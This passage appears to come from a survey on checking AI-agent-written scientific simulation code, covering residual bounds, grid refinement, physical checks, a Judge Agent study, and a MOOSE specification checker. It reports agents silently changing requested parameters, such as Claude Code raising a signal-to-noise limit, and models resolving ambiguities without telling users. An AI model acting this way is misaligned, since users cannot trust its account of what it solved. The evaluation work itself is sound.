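and choose $f$ so that the exact solution is $\sin(2\pi x)$. The equation describes, among other things, the sideways deflection of a compressed column with pinned ends. In these units the column buckles when the coefficient of $u$ reaches $\pi^2 \approx 9.8696$, so 9.86 corresponds to 99.9% of the buckling load. For a vibrating system, the same closeness is called near-resonance.

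Now suppose an agent team returns $\sin(2\pi x) + \sin(\pi x)$. The unwanted term is as large as the solution itself, so the relative error is 100%. Its contribution to the residual is $(\pi^2 - 9.86)\sin(\pi x)$, and the source is $(4\pi^2 - 9.86)\sin(2\pi x)$. The relative residual is therefore

$$\frac{\pi^2 - 9.86}{4\pi^2 - 9.86} \approx \frac{0.0096}{29.62} \approx 0.03\%.$$

An evaluator who accepted any relative residual below 0.1% would pass this answer, because that test ignores the stability constant. The compressive load raises the constant from $1/\pi^2 \approx 0.1$ to $1/(\pi^2 - 9.86) \approx 104$. Without the load, the same unwanted term would leave a relative residual of 25%. The bound from the previous section still holds with the load, in this case with equality.

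Sometimes the evaluator can compute the constant. *Error Analysis of Nodal Meshless Methods* (2016) defines it for a discretized problem with matrix $\mathbf{A}$ as the largest possible ratio of $\|\mathbf{u}\|$ to $\|\mathbf{A}\mathbf{u}\|$, and notes that one can in principle calculate it explicitly. For the column, the standard finite-difference matrix gives about 14 with ten intervals, 94 with twenty and 221 with forty, against a true value of 104. An estimate from a coarse grid could therefore understate the constant by a factor of seven.

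The constant also depends on how one measures the residual and the error. According to *WaSP* (2026), a bound still holds if the evaluator switches to a stricter measure of the residual or a more lenient measure of the error, but it may fail if the evaluator makes the residual measure more lenient or the error measure stricter. For example, a residual small enough to guarantee an accurate temperature may not guarantee an accurate heat flow, which depends on the slope of the temperature.

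For nonlinear equations, the guarantee is only local. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) proves that, under stability assumptions, residual and error are equivalent near a branch of solutions, but other branches can also satisfy the equation. For example, an ideal column slightly above its buckling load has three equilibrium shapes: straight, bowed left and bowed right. All three have zero residual, but a real column does not stay straight.

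When a reference solution is available, researchers tend not to rely on the residual alone. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) train language models to write solvers and reward each program mainly for how close its solution is to the reference. They multiply that score by a residual score, which compares the program's residual with the reference's, so a program gains nothing by having a smaller residual than the reference.

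### Refining the grid

Grid refinement estimates the discretization error directly, without a stability constant. On fine enough grids, a computed quantity such as the bar's midpoint temperature behaves like $f(h) \approx f_0 + A h^p$, where $f_0$ is the value that the program would reach on an infinitely fine grid. There are three unknowns, so three grids are enough to find them. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be the results on the fine, medium and coarse grids, each spacing being $r$ times the next finer one. Bect, Zio and colleagues (2021), in *On the quantification of discretization uncertainty*, give the solution as

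$$\hat p = \frac{1}{\ln r}\,\ln\frac{f_3 - f_2}{f_2 - f_1}, \qquad \hat f_0 = f_1 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{r^{\hat p} - 1}.$$

The second formula is Richardson extrapolation. Roache's grid convergence index turns the same correction into a margin of error around the fine-grid result:

$$f_1 \pm F_s\,\frac{|f_1 - f_2|}{r^{\hat p} - 1}.$$

The safety factor $F_s$ is included because the power law is only approximate. Roache recommends a factor of 3 in general, or 1.25 when the order is known from theory and the evaluator has checked that the grids are fine enough for the power law to hold.

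Here is the calculation for the metal bar, with the time step quartered at each refinement, for the correct program and for the one with half the diffusivity:

| | Correct program | Half the diffusivity |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, 10 intervals | 36.84 | 61.00 |
| Midpoint, 20 intervals | 37.16 | 61.04 |
| Midpoint, 40 intervals | 37.24 | 61.05 |
| Observed order | 2.02 | 1.99 |
| Extrapolated value | 37.270 | 61.050 |
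| Margin with $F_s = 1.25$ | ±0.033 | ±0.004 |

The true midpoint temperature is 37.271 degrees. For the correct program, extrapolation removes nearly all of the remaining error, and the margin includes the true value. Without the safety factor, the margin would have narrowly missed it. The faulty program looks better on every measure that an evaluator could check without knowing the true value. Its order of convergence is almost exactly 2, and its margin is about eight times narrower. Refinement measures how far a result is from the value the program converges to, and the faulty program converges to a value 24 degrees too high.

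When the equations in the code are right, the index has a good record. Bect and colleagues tested it on 54 versions of a bending-beam problem with an exact solution, computing the deflection at four points in each. With a safety factor of 3, the range contained the true value every time. However, they tested only one smooth problem with a deliberately generous factor, and the index doesn't state how likely the range is to contain the true value. They also tried 23 statistical models that supply such probabilities. Some gave narrower ranges that still nearly always contained the true value, but others gave ranges that were too narrow or far too wide for their stated probabilities.

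Engineers still use the index routinely. *Mixing of miscible liquids* (2026), for example, reports a numerical uncertainty of 2.39% in the power drawn by a stirred tank. But engineers often apply the index less strictly than Roache advised. *Aggregation Effects on Heat Transfer in Viscoplastic Nanofluid Entrance Flows* (2026) treats 1.25 as the factor for three-grid studies in general and estimates the order from the same three grids.

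The method also works only if the results approach their limit steadily. *Evaluating Uncertainties in CFD Simulations of Patient-Specific Aorta Models* (2023), on simulated blood flow, checks the ratio of successive changes in the results and accepts extrapolation only if the ratio is between 0 and 1. A negative ratio means the results oscillate, and a ratio above 1 means they diverge. The method can also fail when there are shocks, because the power law assumes a smooth solution. In *Grid-converged Solution and Analysis of the Unsteady Viscous Flow* (2017), a study of a shock tube, the scheme had no well-defined order in practice, so the study only checked that three successive indices fell on a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

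Agent teams could run this test with little extra work. AutoNumerics already runs its programs on two grids, and a third would be enough to calculate an observed order of convergence and a margin of error.

### Conservation, symmetry, limits and stability

Physical laws give tests that don't depend on the grid at all. In the bar, heat can leave only through the ends, so the total has to obey

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int_0^1 u\,dx \;=\; \alpha\,\big[u_x(1,t) - u_x(0,t)\big].$$

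An evaluator who computes the right side with the requested diffusivity will find that the faulty program loses heat at only half the required rate. If the evaluator uses the program's own diffusivity instead, the two sides agree and the check misses the mistake. The test is very weak when the ends are insulated, because the right side is zero and total heat stays constant for every value of $\alpha$. Even a program that never changed the starting temperatures would pass. Finite-volume methods are also built to satisfy such balances on any grid, so a perfect balance is no evidence that the grid is fine enough.

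Symmetry is a similar check. The starting temperature $100\sin(\pi x)$ is symmetric about the midpoint, so every later profile should be too. A lopsided profile would reveal a mistake at one boundary, but a wrong diffusivity would leave it symmetric. Ning and colleagues describe a subtler error in code that rotates a field expressed in spherical harmonics (wave patterns on a sphere). They deliberately transposed the rotation, which turned the field the wrong way. The faulty version still left the field unchanged for a zero rotation, had a working inverse and preserved lengths. The error appeared only when they compared the reconstructed field with the correct values in particular directions.

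Checking that a solution stays within known limits catches cruder errors. The bar can never be colder than its ends or hotter than its initial maximum, and a chemical concentration can't be negative. The faulty midpoint of 61 degrees would pass this check because it is between 0 and 100. These checks can also raise false alarms, since some accurate schemes overshoot slightly beside a sharp jump.

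Another group of tests compares runs with each other, using rules for how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. Software engineers call these rules metamorphic specifications. For example, doubling the bar's starting temperature should double every later temperature, and doubling the diffusivity should give the same profile in half the time. The second test would catch a program that ignored the user's diffusivity, but neither test would catch one that always halved it.

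Stability conditions apply to the method, and an evaluator can check them before running anything. For the simple scheme used for the bar, the condition is $\alpha\Delta t/\Delta x^2 \le 1/2$. For many explicit schemes that carry a wave at speed $c$, it is the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) condition $c\,\Delta t/\Delta x \le 1$, which keeps the wave from crossing more than one cell per step. Meeting these conditions prevents errors from growing without limit, but it doesn't make them small. The faulty bar program uses a lower diffusivity, so it is further from the stability limit than the correct one. Cai and colleagues list excessive diffusion, which smears out sharp features, among the faults of programs that run and return arrays of the right shape.

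The faulty bar program passes the tests for refinement, symmetry, temperature limits, scaling and stability. It fails the residual and heat balance tests, but only if whoever runs them takes the diffusivity from the request instead of the code.

### The Judge Agent

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, put many of these tests into one automated checker and counted how many wrong results got past it. A planning agent first turns the user's description into a specification with six parts: domain, equations, boundary conditions, initial conditions, quantities to report and tolerance. The Judge Agent then makes five checks before any code runs:

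1. The units are consistent.
2. The boundary and initial conditions are compatible with the problem.
3. The problem is well posed, meaning that it has exactly one solution and that small changes in the data change it only slightly, and the chosen scheme is stable.
4. The specification assigns the problem to the right class.
5. The computer can afford the resolution that the tolerance requires.

If a check fails, the system redesigns its plan up to three times or rejects the problem and gives a reason. If the checks pass, a third agent writes and runs the solver. The Judge then checks the output for conservation, symmetry, monotonic behaviour, physical limits and residuals. It also applies an entropy condition, which rules out shocks that satisfy the equations but cannot occur in nature.

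Yang counted silent failures, which are wrong answers given with no warning, over 134 cases. Without the Judge, there were 56 (42%). The five early checks reduced that to 8 (6%), and the audit reduced it further to 2 (1.5%).

The best evidence comes from 72 of these cases. Twelve scientists from 12 institutions each submitted six problems that they had already solved in their own research. A coordinator from outside the company collected all the problems before any run, and Yang fixed the definition of success in advance. The coordinator also graded them by difficulty:

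| Difficulty | Tasks | Correct with the Judge | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 18 | 18 (100%) | 14 (78%) |
| Standard | 30 | 27 (90%) | 17 (57%) |
| Frontier | 24 | 19 (79%) | 7 (29%) |
| All | 72 | 64 (89%) | 38 (53%) |

The 89% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 95%. Of the eight unsuccessful tasks, the Judge correctly rejected three as ill posed and turned away two because of ambiguous wording. Two others ran out of memory, and one gave a wrong answer. This record is better for a user than 89% suggests, because seven of the eight failures came with a warning.

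Most of the benefit came from examining the problem and the method before the run. When Yang removed the well-posedness check, the number of tasks solved correctly fell from 64 to 50. Removing the audit instead left that number at 64, but the number also free of quality problems fell from 58 to 52. The Judge rejected a Helmholtz equation at resonance, the extreme case of the column example, but it wrongly accepted 2 of 20 inputs with subtle mathematical flaws. Both were so ill-conditioned that small errors in the data could grow by a factor of more than $10^{12}$.

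The two remaining silent failures were at bifurcations, which are parameter values where one branch of solutions splits into several. One was a buckling problem and the other a flow near a critical speed, and in both the program followed the wrong branch. A residual test can't detect this error because every branch satisfies the equations, and a symmetry test may favour the wrong branch. Yang proposes changing a parameter by 5%, solving again and flagging the result if the solution changes by more than half. Neither this idea nor two related ones had been implemented or tested.

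The headline figures warrant caution, partly because Yang is the only author and founded the company that develops the system, which Yang acknowledges in the paper as a significant conflict of interest. The outside coordinator and the published code reduce this concern, and three outside researchers reproduced the results on the 12 development problems. But Yang had used those 12 problems to design the checks, so success on them was expected, and they still count towards the 134.

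Yang wrote the other 50 cases to probe the system's limits, and only ten of them test for answers that meet the error bound but have the wrong physical behaviour. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, as Yang says. Yang reports two misses among those ten, but the itemised list shows three, which would raise the overall figure from 1.5% to at least 2.2%. The paper also describes the five checks and the language model inconsistently. Any pooled percentage depends on the mix of easy and adversarial cases, so 1.5% isn't a prediction for a new user's problem.

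Yang used the scientists' own solutions as the answer key and had no independent measure of their accuracy. The reported time saving, a median factor of 480 across 12 domains, depends on experts' own estimates of how long the work takes them. In the largest experiment, on 200 medical CT scans, image quality averaged 31.7 decibels, compared with 32.1 for an expert's settings. Because decibels are logarithmic, this gap corresponds to about 10% more mean squared error, although Yang describes the result as 99% of expert quality.

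Some of the rise from 53% without the Judge to 89% with it may also come from trying again. Each rejection gives the system another attempt, and successful tasks used between one and two redesigns on average. A control group with the same number of fresh attempts and no Judge would separate the effect of retrying from the effect of the Judge itself.

### Ready-made checks and written ones

In September 2026, Ning and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They had agents repair programs that had failed tasks in SciCode, a benchmark of research-level scientific programming. Every agent received the relevant checks in writing, with the test inputs and tolerances, and could run ordinary Python. Half the agents could also call a ready-made program that carried out the checks. A separate grader scored the repaired programs with hidden tests.

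| Tasks | Written checks only | Ready-made checks as well |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 SciCode tasks | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Another 7 SciCode tasks | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| 12 PDE tasks | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The differences are small. Over the two SciCode groups, the total was 29 out of 30 with the ready-made checks and 26 with the written ones. The ready-made checks did better on three tasks, the written ones did better on one, and eleven tied, which could easily happen by chance ($p = 0.625$). For the first group, the 95% interval for the difference is −12.5 to 43.75 percentage points, and a single task accounts for the whole gap. On another 12 SciCode tasks, which the researchers had used to develop earlier checks, both totals were 13 out of 24.

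Two other comparisons gave larger differences (3 against 7 out of 10, and 16 against 21 out of 28). The first used the tasks on which the researchers had developed the checks. The second used fluid-flow tasks selected because an attempt with written guidance had failed, which favours the ready-made checks. The ready-made checks reduced the agents' output by about 31% on the PDE tasks, but nearly doubled the computing time for running code on the 15 SciCode tasks.

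Both groups had the checks in some form, so these results don't show how much the checks helped. The records show that all 15 starting programs were wrong, but only 3 violated any of the checks. In the task with the largest gain, the starting program passed all five of its checks, and the agents that succeeded wrote their own Python code to find its faults, which were in the pressure and the handling of periodic boundaries.

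Ning and colleagues tested the checks for the second group of seven tasks beforehand. The checks accepted correct programs in all 36 evaluations and detected all seven planted faults, but they later flagged only one of the seven programs that agents got wrong on their own. Each planted fault targeted a particular check, whereas the agents' mistakes could be anywhere in the program. A failed check was therefore good evidence of a mistake, but passing the checks was only weak evidence that a program was correct.

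Yang's early checks caught 48 of 56 silent failures, a far higher share than in the SciCode study. Many of Yang's cases involved missing conditions, ill-posed problems or unstable schemes, which general mathematical checks are designed to find. The SciCode tasks, by contrast, were fully specified, and a program failed if any one of its parts was wrong.

### Measuring what the checks miss

To find out how far such checks can replace a known answer, evaluators would have to try them on problems whose answers they know but keep hidden. Agent teams would solve the problems, and people who had not seen the programs would write the checks from the problem statements alone. Evaluators would then count the wrong results that passed and the right results that failed. They should use mistakes the agents make themselves, because planted faults predicted performance poorly in *Rules to Tools*. If a check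 estimates the size of the error, evaluators should compare the estimate with the true error, as Bect and colleagues did for the beam, but with programs written by agents.

The problems should include near-resonant equations, shocks and bifurcations, with a separate count for each, because checks could do well on average yet never catch an error at a bifurcation. If the checks caught all of 59 independent wrong results of one kind, that would be enough for evaluators to conclude with 95% confidence that the checks miss fewer than 5% of such errors. A team that is right nine times in ten would need about 600 runs to produce 59 wrong results.

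## Checking that the code solves the requested problem

A converged run shows that the computer solved some set of equations, but not necessarily the ones the user asked for. The bar program with half the requested diffusivity converges at the right order, stays within the physical limits and loses heat exactly as its equation requires. An evaluator could catch the error only by taking the diffusivity from the request instead of the code. The direct remedy is to compare every term, coefficient and condition in the code with the request.

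### Plausible solutions to other problems

Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, had a language model set up simulations of underground carbon storage. One request was to inject carbon dioxide at 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, then stop and follow the gas until day 3,650. The model wrote input files that specified 5 or 10 kg per second and no stop. If injection continued to day 3,650, it would have put about 6 or 12 times the requested mass underground. The runs still passed the mass-balance check, which compared the increase in stored gas with the mass injected under each file's own settings.

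Taverniers and colleagues also planted seven faults in another simulation and switched off the checks that normally precede a run. Five of the faulty files crashed or failed a physics check, but the other two ran and passed. One of those two gave the sealing rock above the reservoir the same permeability as the reservoir. That permeability is physically possible, so only a comparison with the requested rock layers would reveal the mistake.

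An error can also imitate the effect the user wants to study. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows a researcher with no simulation experience who used GPT and Claude to model graphene growth in a hot tube, where methane flows in and reacts on a copper surface. For gas density $\rho$, velocity $\mathbf{u}$ and methane fraction $Y$, the transport term should be $\nabla\cdot(\rho\mathbf{u}Y)$. Without guidance from the literature, GPT and Claude both omitted the density and used $\nabla\cdot(\mathbf{u}Y)$.

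If methane is evenly mixed, $Y$ is constant and the correct term is $Y\,\nabla\cdot(\rho\mathbf{u})$, which is zero in steady flow because mass is conserved. The models instead used $Y\,\nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}$, which isn't zero because the gas expands about fourfold as it heats up. This created a false source or sink of methane wherever the temperature changed. The program still converged and showed a dip in methane around the copper, where a reaction would cause one. An attempted fix made methane fall to 27% of its inlet value, which also looked like the effect of a reaction. Switching the reaction off exposes the error, because the methane should then stay uniform.

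GPT set the inlet velocity to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the mistake went unnoticed through 13 further prompts because the test checked the flow's shape but not its speed.

Such errors turn up in other software too. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark built on a water-chemistry simulator, reports that an agent using GPT 5.2 often wrote scripts that ran but did not represent the scenario in the question. In the older *FEABench* study, Mudur, Cui and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro operate COMSOL, a commercial finite-element program. On average 88% of the agent's commands executed, but it produced a valid value for the requested quantity on only 2 of 15 problems. Only one of those values was within 10% of the correct answer. That value was 20 °C, which is a default temperature in COMSOL, and the correct answer was 18.3 °C.

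### Reading the equation back from the file

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, automated the comparison for MOOSE, the framework for which MOOSEnger writes input files. MOOSE suits this purpose because its files list an equation term by term. To see how, multiply the bar's heat equation by a test function $\psi$ that is zero at both ends, integrate along the bar, and integrate the second-derivative term by parts:

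$$\int_0^1 \psi\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}\,dx \;+\; \int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\,dx \;=\; 0.$$

The solution must satisfy this for every such $\psi$. In a MOOSE file, each integral is an object called a kernel, and the boundary and initial conditions have objects of their own. Here is the relevant part of a file for the bar, with the diffusivity halved by mistake:

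```
[Kernels]
  [rate_of_change]
    type = TimeDerivative
    variable = u
  []
  [conduction]
    type = CoefDiffusion
    variable = u
    coef = 0.5
  []
[]
[ICs]
  [start]
    type = FunctionIC
    variable = u
    function = 'sin(pi*x)*100'
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [cold_ends]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = u
    boundary = 'left right'
    value = 0
  []
[]
```

A program can look up each kernel in a table to find which term it adds, and so reconstruct the equation that the file encodes. It then compares this equation with a specification of the requested problem. By Song and colleagues' rules, the bar file would get these verdicts:

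| Item | Requested | In the file | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-of-change term | present | present | satisfied |
| Conduction term | present | present | satisfied |
| Diffusivity | 1 | 0.5 | violated |
| Temperature at both ends | 0 | 0 | satisfied |
| Starting temperature | 100*sin(pi*x) | sin(pi*x)*100 | unresolved |

The starting temperature is unresolved because the checker treats two formulas as equal only if their text is identical. It also leaves an item unresolved when the file contains an object that isn't in the checker's table. A file passes only if every item is satisfied, so a gap in the table can't make a wrong file pass. Missing and extra terms both count as violations, and numbers must agree to within one part in a million.

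Before comparing, the checker removes differences that don't affect the problem. For example, it combines two conduction terms with coefficients 0.4 and 0.6 into one term with coefficient 1. It doesn't use a language model, and it finds the halved diffusivity, which grid refinement missed, before the simulation runs.

### How often a working file solves a different problem

Song and colleagues assembled MooseBench, a benchmark of 220 simulation requests written in ordinary engineering language. Each request has an expert's input file as its reference. The requests cover heat conduction, elasticity, plasticity, flow through porous rock and the evolution of material microstructure. They asked three models to write a complete input file in a single call. They later tested newer models, which first had to write down the specification the file would implement.

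| Model | Wrote a specification first | Files that ran (of 220) | With a violation | Unresolved items only | Fully satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 145 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 112 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | no | 91 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | yes | 143 | 97 (68%) | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | yes | 133 | 40 (30%) | 18 | 75 |

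The test of whether a file ran was lenient. A file passed if MOOSE finished, began solving before any error, or reported no error within two seconds. Counting only files that ran to completion changes the violation rate little, to between 39% and 56% for the first three models. Of these models' 180 violating files, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition. Only seven differed from the reference solely in domain size or simulation length.

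These rates are for models working without a harness. Each model had one attempt and could not run its file, and OpenAI's models had their reasoning turned off. An agent team may well do better, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. MOOSEnger's ten files all passed a language model's check for alignment, but the prompts given to MOOSEnger spelled out the equation and every constant.

A violation matters only if it changes the answer. Song and colleagues tested this on 98 of the requests, which they chose before generating any files. They ran the first three models' files for these requests and measured each result's relative distance from the reference solution at fixed points. The error exceeded 1% in 56 of the 63 comparable files with a violation and in 6 of the 48 fully satisfied files. The median error was 193% for the violating files and 0.004% for the satisfied ones.

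This comparison covers fewer than half of the 294 files, because the others failed, used a different domain or duration, or had no output that could be matched with a reference. After seeing an earlier version of the results, Song and colleagues changed one rule so that the checker no longer flags a solver's starting guess in a steady problem. Without that change, the count would have been 56 of 66 instead of 56 of 63, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

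One violating file still gave the right answer. It described the stretching of an elastic bar as an equivalent diffusion problem, which the checker didn't recognize. Two satisfied files, however, were off by about 100% although their equations, coefficients and boundary conditions were all correct. Their solutions change sharply within a layer about 0.3 mm wide, but their grid spacings were 1 and 2 mm. The expert files used even coarser grids, so the reference solutions were unreliable too. Refining the grid could have revealed these errors, which comparing equations cannot detect.

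### Testing the checker itself

Every percentage above depends on the checker, so Song and colleagues tested it by making changes with known effects to the expert files. They made 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming variables, reordering blocks and splitting one term into two. The checker's result stayed the same every time. A simpler program that compared the files object by object wrongly flagged every rewrite except the reorderings, 742 in total.

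Song and colleagues also made 1,313 harmful changes, including deleting terms, doubling coefficients, altering boundary values and reversing the sign of reactions. The checker flagged 1,286 of these and correctly identified the kind of violation. It left nine unresolved and could not reconstruct an equation for the other 18, so none of the harmful changes passed. They reran a sample in MOOSE to confirm the labels. All 77 rewritten files gave the same solution as the originals, and 75 of 80 comparable harmful changes altered the solution.

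This is strong evidence that the checker responds to the mathematics rather than the wording of the file. It is weaker evidence that the checker catches the mistakes agents make, because planted faults predicted those poorly in Ning and colleagues' study. The results on real model output are more reassuring, since the checker flagged 56 of the 62 files that were off by more than 1%, counting violating and satisfied files together.

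### Repair against a misread request

Song and colleagues tested whether the checker's report could also help a model repair its own file. A deployed system has no expert reference, so each model first wrote its own specification from the request. It then wrote an input file and got one chance to correct it. In one version of the experiment, the model was told only to review the file against the request and its specification. In another, it received the checker's list of differences between the file and that specification.

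They scored each file from 0 to 1 against the expert reference:

$$S = \frac{\text{total weight of satisfied items}}{\text{total weight of all items}}.$$

A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, and a wrong coefficient has a weight of 0.7. These weights are based on a judgment about how much each error typically matters, and a halved diffusivity lowers the score only slightly even though it makes the temperature at the bar's midpoint 24 degrees too high.

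The report did better than the self-check for GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B, by 0.024 each. It did worse for GPT-5.4 (by 0.037), GPT-5.4 mini (by 0.018) and GPT-6 Luna (by 0.048). For the remaining two models, the difference could have been due to chance.

Most of the harm came from errors in the models' own specifications. Suppose a user asks for a diffusivity of 1, and the model writes 0.5 in its specification but 1 in the file. The checker correctly reports that the two disagree, and the model then changes the correct value in the file to 0.5. Of the 35 cases in which the checker's report led GPT-5.4 mini to make its file worse, 28 followed this pattern, as did 30 of 54 for GPT-5.4. More of GPT-5.4's files ran after this repair than after the self-check (143 against 138), so an evaluator who checked only whether files ran would have preferred the damaging repair.

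To confirm the cause, Song and colleagues corrected the errors in the specifications in steps and repeated the repairs from the same starting files. These are the scores for GPT-5.4:

| Specification errors corrected | Self-check | Checker's report |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| one third | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| two thirds | 0.817 | 0.843 |
| all that could be corrected | 0.826 | 0.864 |

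Each improvement to the specification improved the report but hardly helped the self-check. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna showed the same trend, and with the full expert reference the report did better than the self-check for all four models tested. The gains are modest and come from a single round of repair. Still, the experiment clearly separates comparing a file with a specification, which a simple program does reliably, from getting the specification right, which is the hard part.

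Another option is to give the language model less to write. Taverniers and colleagues had the model extract the parameters from the request, then used rule-based code to calculate the initial state and well pressures and write those parts of the file. All 20 files produced this way passed the full set of checks, whereas none did when the model had only documentation and examples, though all 20 of those files had a valid structure. However, they developed the rules on the same two problems they used for testing, and a parameter the model misread would still go into the file.

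### Who should write the specification

An evaluation needs a specification written by someone outside the agent team, preferably before that person sees the code. In AutoNumerics, for example, a formulator agent writes the specification. If it misreads the problem, even a perfect comparison of the finished program with that specification would miss the error.

Writing an independent specification is harder than copying numbers from the request. Some values have to be calculated, as in the graphene study, where the inlet velocity followed from the gas flow rates, the pressure, the temperature and the width of the tube. Other choices are left open. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) points out that plain-language descriptions of simulations are inherently underspecified, and that different reasonable readings lead to valid but different simulations. If a user never mentions the ends of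 the bar, cold ends and insulated ends are both defensible, and an evaluator shouldn't fail a team that chooses one and says so.

Agents often don't state how they interpreted an ambiguous request. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) describes agents that were told to use signal-to-noise ratios between 7 and 50. Claude Code silently raised the lower limit to 8, the detection threshold, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read the instruction differently. Neither flagged the ambiguity. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models clarify a scientific request before formulating the task, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resolved ambiguities and contradictions without raising them with the user. A model may therefore reach a correct final specification by guessing.

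A good specification would mark each item as stated in the request, derived from it or left open. The checker could then treat a departure from a stated value as a violation and ask the user to settle any undeclared choice on an open item. A second expert should also review the specification. Song and colleagues had to correct the sign of 38 reaction terms in 34 of their 220 expert files, and before then a model could have been marked wrong for using the correct sign.

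### Literal comparison and ordinary code

Even with a correct specification, the comparison is literal, so it flags a file that uses different units or a mirrored geometry. It also flags a file that doubles the conduction coefficient in a steady bar with fixed end temperatures and no heat source, although the solution is the same straight line. Song and colleagues' checker also ignores the coordinate system. This can be a serious omission because a flat strip and the cross-section of a cylinder can have the same list of terms but different solutions.

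The method also depends on an input language that exposes the equations. Song and colleagues expect it to carry over to FEniCS, FreeFEM and FiPy, where users also write equations term by term, but not directly to OpenFOAM, a widely used program for fluid flow. Solvers written from scratch in Python are even harder to check, because the bar's update rule becomes a line of array arithmetic in which the diffusivity, time step and grid spacing may be combined into one number. A person or a language model then has to work out which equation the code solves.

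*Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can check that code solves the requested problem. Its dataset, Solver2System, has 32 short Python solvers for heat, waves and two kinds of fluid equation, along with a faulty version of each. In one task, models saw a solver's code, its equation, a description in words and a table of numerical results, and had to decide whether all four described the same system. Eight open-weight models reported a disagreement in 63% of cases where the code was faulty and in 47% of cases where nothing was wrong. If half of a team's programs were faulty, a reported disagreement would raise the chance that a given program was faulty only from 50% to about 57%.

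When the fault was in the code, the models attributed it to the numerical results 21% of the time. Replacing meaningful variable names with arbitrary ones made the models worse at finding the inconsistent item, even in some cases where the fault was in the equation or the results. The models evidently relied partly on variable names, but an agent that misreads a request may still choose names that fit the requested problem.

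Stronger models did much better on a simpler task, judging whether a solver was physically valid. Berman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash judge a solver first from reading the code and then after up to six actions in which they could run or modify it. At its higher reasoning setting, Gemini 3.7 was right 93% of the time from reading alone, and running the code added about two percentage points. Gemini 2.5 without reasoning gained nine points from running the code.

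The older model also often rejected faulty programs for the wrong reasons. With reasoning on, 31% of its explanations for correctly rejected programs missed every actual defect, according to a language-model grader whose judgments largely matched a human expert's on 20 of the cases. Gemini 3.7 found at least one real defect in every program it correctly rejected. A correct explanation matters as much as a correct verdict to someone who wants to repair the code.

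The 93% probably overstates how well Gemini 3.7 would catch a misread request. The planted defects caused failures such as runaway growth and false oscillations, and the models had no request to compare the code with. A program with half the requested diffusivity still solves a valid heat equation, so under these instructions the correct verdict would be that it is valid. Running the code can also make a faulty program look correct. In one wave-equation program, Gemini 3.7 overlooked a spurious forcing term, then accepted the program because its saved values matched the expected ones within tolerance. That test covered only behaviour the faulty program had itself produced.

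## Giving the check to a separate agent

An agent that misreads a request can carry the mistake into its own tests, which then pass. Many agent teams therefore hand the checking to a second agent, which did not write the code and works out from the request what the program should do. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

Supporters of a separate checker argue that authors tend to test the cases they thought of while writing, which are the ones their code already handles. A checker that has only the request and the finished program starts without the author's assumptions. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, points out that peer review and independent auditing are valuable for the same reason, since they keep the author's biases out of the verdict. Writing code and testing it also take different skills, so a team can give each job to the model that does it best.

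Opponents reply that agents with different roles may still make the same mistakes. They often run on the same model, or on models trained on largely the same text, so they may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Song cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second agent also uses tokens that the first could have used to run more tests. Agents in a team may also each leave the checking to the others.

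Both sides can accept the same arithmetic:

$$P(\text{wrong and approved}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{approved} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

Suppose a coder gets 10% of its programs wrong. If the checker approves one in ten of those, 1% of all programs are wrong but approved. If the checker shares all of the coder's misreadings, that figure is 10%, however good the checker is at finding mistakes in programs written by others. The dispute is about what share of the coder's wrong programs the checker approves, and the checker's average accuracy does not determine that share.

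### Writing code and writing tests

The most direct evidence comes from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), which extends FEM-Bench, the finite-element benchmark that also scores models on the tests they write. The paper adds 17 harder tasks, including metal that deforms permanently, bending plates, rubber-like materials, interfaces that pull apart, and vibrating structures. The tasks cover 11 distinct problems, since some recur with more or less of the code supplied. Each task asks for a Python function and specifies it in detail, so vague requests are less of a problem than in MooseBench.

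Fifteen models wrote implementations and, separately, tests, with five trials per task. They gave each answer in a single response and could not run any code. An implementation passed if it matched the reference program on every input the researchers had chosen. As in the original benchmark, a test had to accept the reference program and reject faulty ones. These are the results for eight of the models:

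| Model | Correct implementations | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

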